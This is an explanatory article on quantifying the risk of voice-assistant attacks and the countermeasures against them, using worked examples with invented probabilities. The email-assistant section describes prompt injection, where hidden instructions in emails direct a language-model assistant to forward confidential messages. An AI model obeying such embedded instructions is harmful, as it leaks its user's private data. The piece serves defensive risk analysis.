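The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that somebody will exploit a vulnerability within the next 30 days. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2022-25809* gives the self-command weakness an EPSS score of 7.4 per cent, higher than about 92 per cent of listed vulnerabilities. For the near-ultrasound weakness in older Echo Dots, the GCVE database's entry *CVE-2023-33248* gives a score of 0.66 per cent on 25 May 2026. Both figures are forecasts of an attack on anyone, anywhere, so an owner who used 7.4 per cent as the chance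 of an attack on their own Echo would greatly overestimate the risk.

### A broadcast to a million people

Suppose an attacker hides a command in a video and a million people play it. Every percentage in this example is invented, and each person has at most one device.

| Condition | Invented share | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Plays the video | | 1,000,000 |
| Has a device in range | 30% | 300,000 |
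| The device is susceptible | 5% | 15,000 |
| It receives a usable signal | 20% | 3,000 |
| It permits the action | 10% | 300 |
| Nobody interrupts | 50% | 150 |

The attacker gets 150 successes. For an owner who plays the video with a device in range, the average chance of a successful attack is 150 in 300,000, or 1 in 2,000. The chance is 1 in 200 if the device permits the action and zero if it doesn't, however strong the signal.

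Doubling any one of these percentages doubles the result, so which one matters most depends on how far each could plausibly be from its starting value. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their starting values. The low and high values are also invented.

| Input changed | Low value | High value | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device in range | 15% | 60% | 75 to 300 |
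| Susceptible | 0.1% | 50% | 3 to 1,500 |
| Usable signal | 1% | 40% | 8 to 300 |
| Action permitted | 1% | 80% | 15 to 1,200 |
| No interruption | 25% | 90% | 75 to 270 |

Susceptibility has the widest range because the evidence could support a high or low value. No device obeyed the Devil's Whisper songs in the 2023 retest, but a newly discovered flaw in a best-selling speaker could expose a large share of homes. Permission has the next widest range because it depends on whether the attacker tries to switch on a lamp or make a payment. Testing current speakers would therefore improve the estimate more than measuring how many viewers own one.

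### One home and twenty tries

Now suppose a neighbour tries to control one speaker. Each try has an invented 10 per cent chance of meeting all the conditions, and the neighbour makes 20 tries. The chance that every try fails is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

This is correct only if the tries are independent and nobody notices the failures. To allow for an owner who may notice, let *p* be the chance that a try succeeds and *q* the chance that the owner ends the attack after a failed try. The chance that the attack continues after any one try is *x* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), and the chance of a success within *n* tries is

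*p* × (1 − *x*^*n*) / (1 − *x*)

The following table uses this formula where the owner may notice. All inputs are again invented.

| Change to the starting case | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| 5% chance per try | 64% |
| 1% chance per try | 18% |
| Only 5 tries | 41% |
| 10% chance that the owner ends the attack after each failure | 52% |
| 30% chance that the owner ends the attack after each failure | 27% |
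| The attack always works in one home in ten and never in the rest | 10% |

The last row changes the estimate most, even though the average success rate is still 10 per cent. If the attack cannot work in this home, trying it 20 times does not raise the chance of success.

Real homes are probably somewhere between those extremes. In Esposito's experiments, an Echo carried out commands it played aloud far more often with objects close by than beside a bare wall or in the open. Of the 18 owners in his survey, ten kept theirs among objects, five near a wall and three in the open. A speaker normally stays in the same place between attempts, so one failure makes another more likely.

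The result also doesn't measure harm. If the neighbour can only switch a lamp, and the owner would pay $50 to avoid the nuisance, the expected harm is about $44. If the same command opens the front door and leads to a $5,000 burglary, the expected harm is about $4,400. Both figures apply only if the neighbour exists. For an owner with a one in 10,000 chance of meeting such a neighbour in a given year, dividing them by 10,000 gives an expected annual harm of less than half a cent for the lamp and 44 cents for the burglary.

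### An official whose assistant reads email

In this example, a government official lets a language-model assistant read work email and send replies. An attacker sends ten emails in a year, each containing a hidden instruction to forward confidential messages. An attempt fails if the official never asks the assistant about that email, the model doesn't follow the instruction, the assistant lacks permission to forward anything, or the official stops the forwarding. The starting, low and high values below are all invented.

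| Input | Starting value | Low value | High value | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 10 | 1 | 50 | $2,500 to $118,000 |
| Assistant reads the email | 50% | 10% | 100% | $5,000 to $49,000 |
| Model follows the instruction | 2% | 0.2% | 20% | $2,500 to $224,000 |
| Assistant can forward messages | 50% | 5% | 100% | $2,500 to $49,000 |
| Official does not stop it | 50% | 10% | 100% | $5,000 to $49,000 |
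| Harm from a leak | $1 million | $1,000 | $100 million | $25 to $2.5 million |

With the starting values, each email has a 0.25 per cent chance of causing a leak. Ten independent emails have about a 2.5 per cent chance of causing at least one leak, and the expected harm is about $24,700. That chance is about one thirty-fifth of the neighbour's chance of success, but the expected harm is more than 500 times that of the unwanted lamp command.

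Harm has the widest range in the table because, unlike a probability, it has no upper limit. Even a model that followed every malicious instruction would do so only 50 times as often as the model in the starting case. The harm from a leak might be trivial if the messages concern lunch, or enormous if they reveal a negotiating position. The official therefore needs to start by finding out what is in the mailbox, which requires no knowledge of language models.

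Nassi and colleagues rate an attack's financial, operational, safety and privacy effects separately and keep the worst rating. A loss above $10,000 is "critical", and so is the theft of emails or passwords. They then use a grid to combine this rating with the attack's likelihood. A critical effect counts as a critical risk if the attack is very likely, but only a low risk if it is very unlikely.

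Keeping the worst rating is sensible, because a leak is no less serious when nobody loses money. But stolen emails then count as critical both for the official and for somebody whose inbox contains only receipts. The scale is useful for ranking attacks on an average user. For the official, a dollar estimate, even a very uncertain one, is better at preserving the difference between these two cases.

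There is a 97.5 per cent chance that nothing leaks that year and a 2.5 per cent chance of losing $1 million, so the average loss of $24,700 matches neither outcome. A large government department might be content to use the average across many officials, but someone who would lose their career over a single leak probably would not.

### Where multiplying goes wrong

Each percentage in a chain should apply to the cases that have passed the earlier conditions. For two conditions *A* and *B*, the rule is

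P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B*, given *A*)

People often use the overall chance of *B* instead, because it is easier to find. For the broadcast, the analyst might know that 10 per cent of all devices permit the action and that half of all owners would not interrupt it, which gives 150 successes. But owners who never open the settings may also be the least likely to notice a strange reply. If 90 per cent of the owners whose devices permit the action fail to interrupt it, there are 270 successes.

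The error can be much larger if all four of the later percentages in the broadcast are shares of the 300,000 devices in range. The number that obey could then be anywhere from zero, if no device meets all four conditions, to 15,000, if the same devices meet every condition. Both extremes are unlikely, but 150 is only one of the possible results within that range.

Splitting an attack into more steps can also make it look less likely than it is. An analyst who gives one step a 50 per cent chance may later divide it into three and give each part 50 per cent, which reduces the estimate for the original step to 12.5 per cent without any new evidence. *The Promptware Kill Chain* warns that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time. Multiplying probabilities for all seven of its stages would therefore underestimate the chance of an attack that needs only three.

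Using an average also assumes that the attacker picks a target at random. If two speakers in a corridor of 20 flats always obey a command through the door and the other 18 never do, a random choice succeeds 10 per cent of the time, but an attacker who tries every door will find one that obeys. Attackers can choose the moment and the command as well. The broadcaster who tries to control lamps instead of making payments may raise the share of devices that permit the action from 10 to 80 per cent, though controlling a lamp is worth less to a criminal.

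The last problem is that devices running the same software are not independent. A susceptibility of 5 per cent could mean that one device in 20 is always susceptible, or that there is a 5 per cent chance of a flaw that exposes every device at once. The expected number of successes is 150 in both cases. In the second, however, there are no successes 95 per cent of the time and 3,000 the rest of the time, so a company preparing for the worst would plan for 3,000.

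Language-model assistants make this second pattern more likely. *The Promptware Kill Chain* notes that one web page or document containing a malicious instruction can affect every user whose assistant retrieves it. Likewise, one fix on the company's servers can reach many users.

### Choosing measures for each case

An owner exposed to a broadcast can do little about susceptibility except install updates, but can restrict what the assistant may do. If the speaker now accepts orders without a code, adding a random four-digit purchase code would reduce the chance of an unwanted order from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2 million, provided the recording can try only one code. Saying the code adds a few seconds to each order, and someone might overhear it. Moving the speaker away from the television is free, but the speaker may then hear its owner less well from the sofa. Few people would find it worthwhile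 to mute the speaker during every film, because they could not then ask it to dim the lights.

In the neighbour's case, the easiest useful measure is for the owner to occasionally check the command history and the list of paired devices. If that gives the owner a 10 per cent chance of ending the attack after each failed try, the neighbour's chance of success falls from 88 to 52 per cent. Muting the microphone at night and before going out protects the speaker when a neighbour is most likely to try, but the owner has to remember to do it, and someone who relies on voice control in bed may be unable to mute it at night.

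If an assistant controls only lamps and its owner has no reason to suspect anyone, an expected loss of less than half a cent a year doesn't justify pressing a button every night. Removing the front door from voice control is easier to justify, since the owner does it once and loses only the convenience of opening the door when their hands are full. Someone who fears a former partner should start by changing the account password and checking who can use the smart-home app.

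The official can withdraw the assistant's permission to send or forward anything but still let it summarise email. If this lowers the chance that it can leak messages from 50 to 5 per cent, the expected harm falls from $24,700 to $2,500. If the official then spends two extra minutes a day sending replies by hand, that time costs $440 over 220 working days at $60 an hour.

Disconnecting email would remove the remaining $2,500. If the official then loses ten minutes a day instead of two, the extra cost is $1,760, so disconnection is still worthwhile by $740. It would stop being worthwhile if a leak cost less than about $700,000. These savings, like the other inputs, are invented, and they leave out one danger of the middle option. An assistant that can only read email can still give the official a false summary, and the official may act on it.
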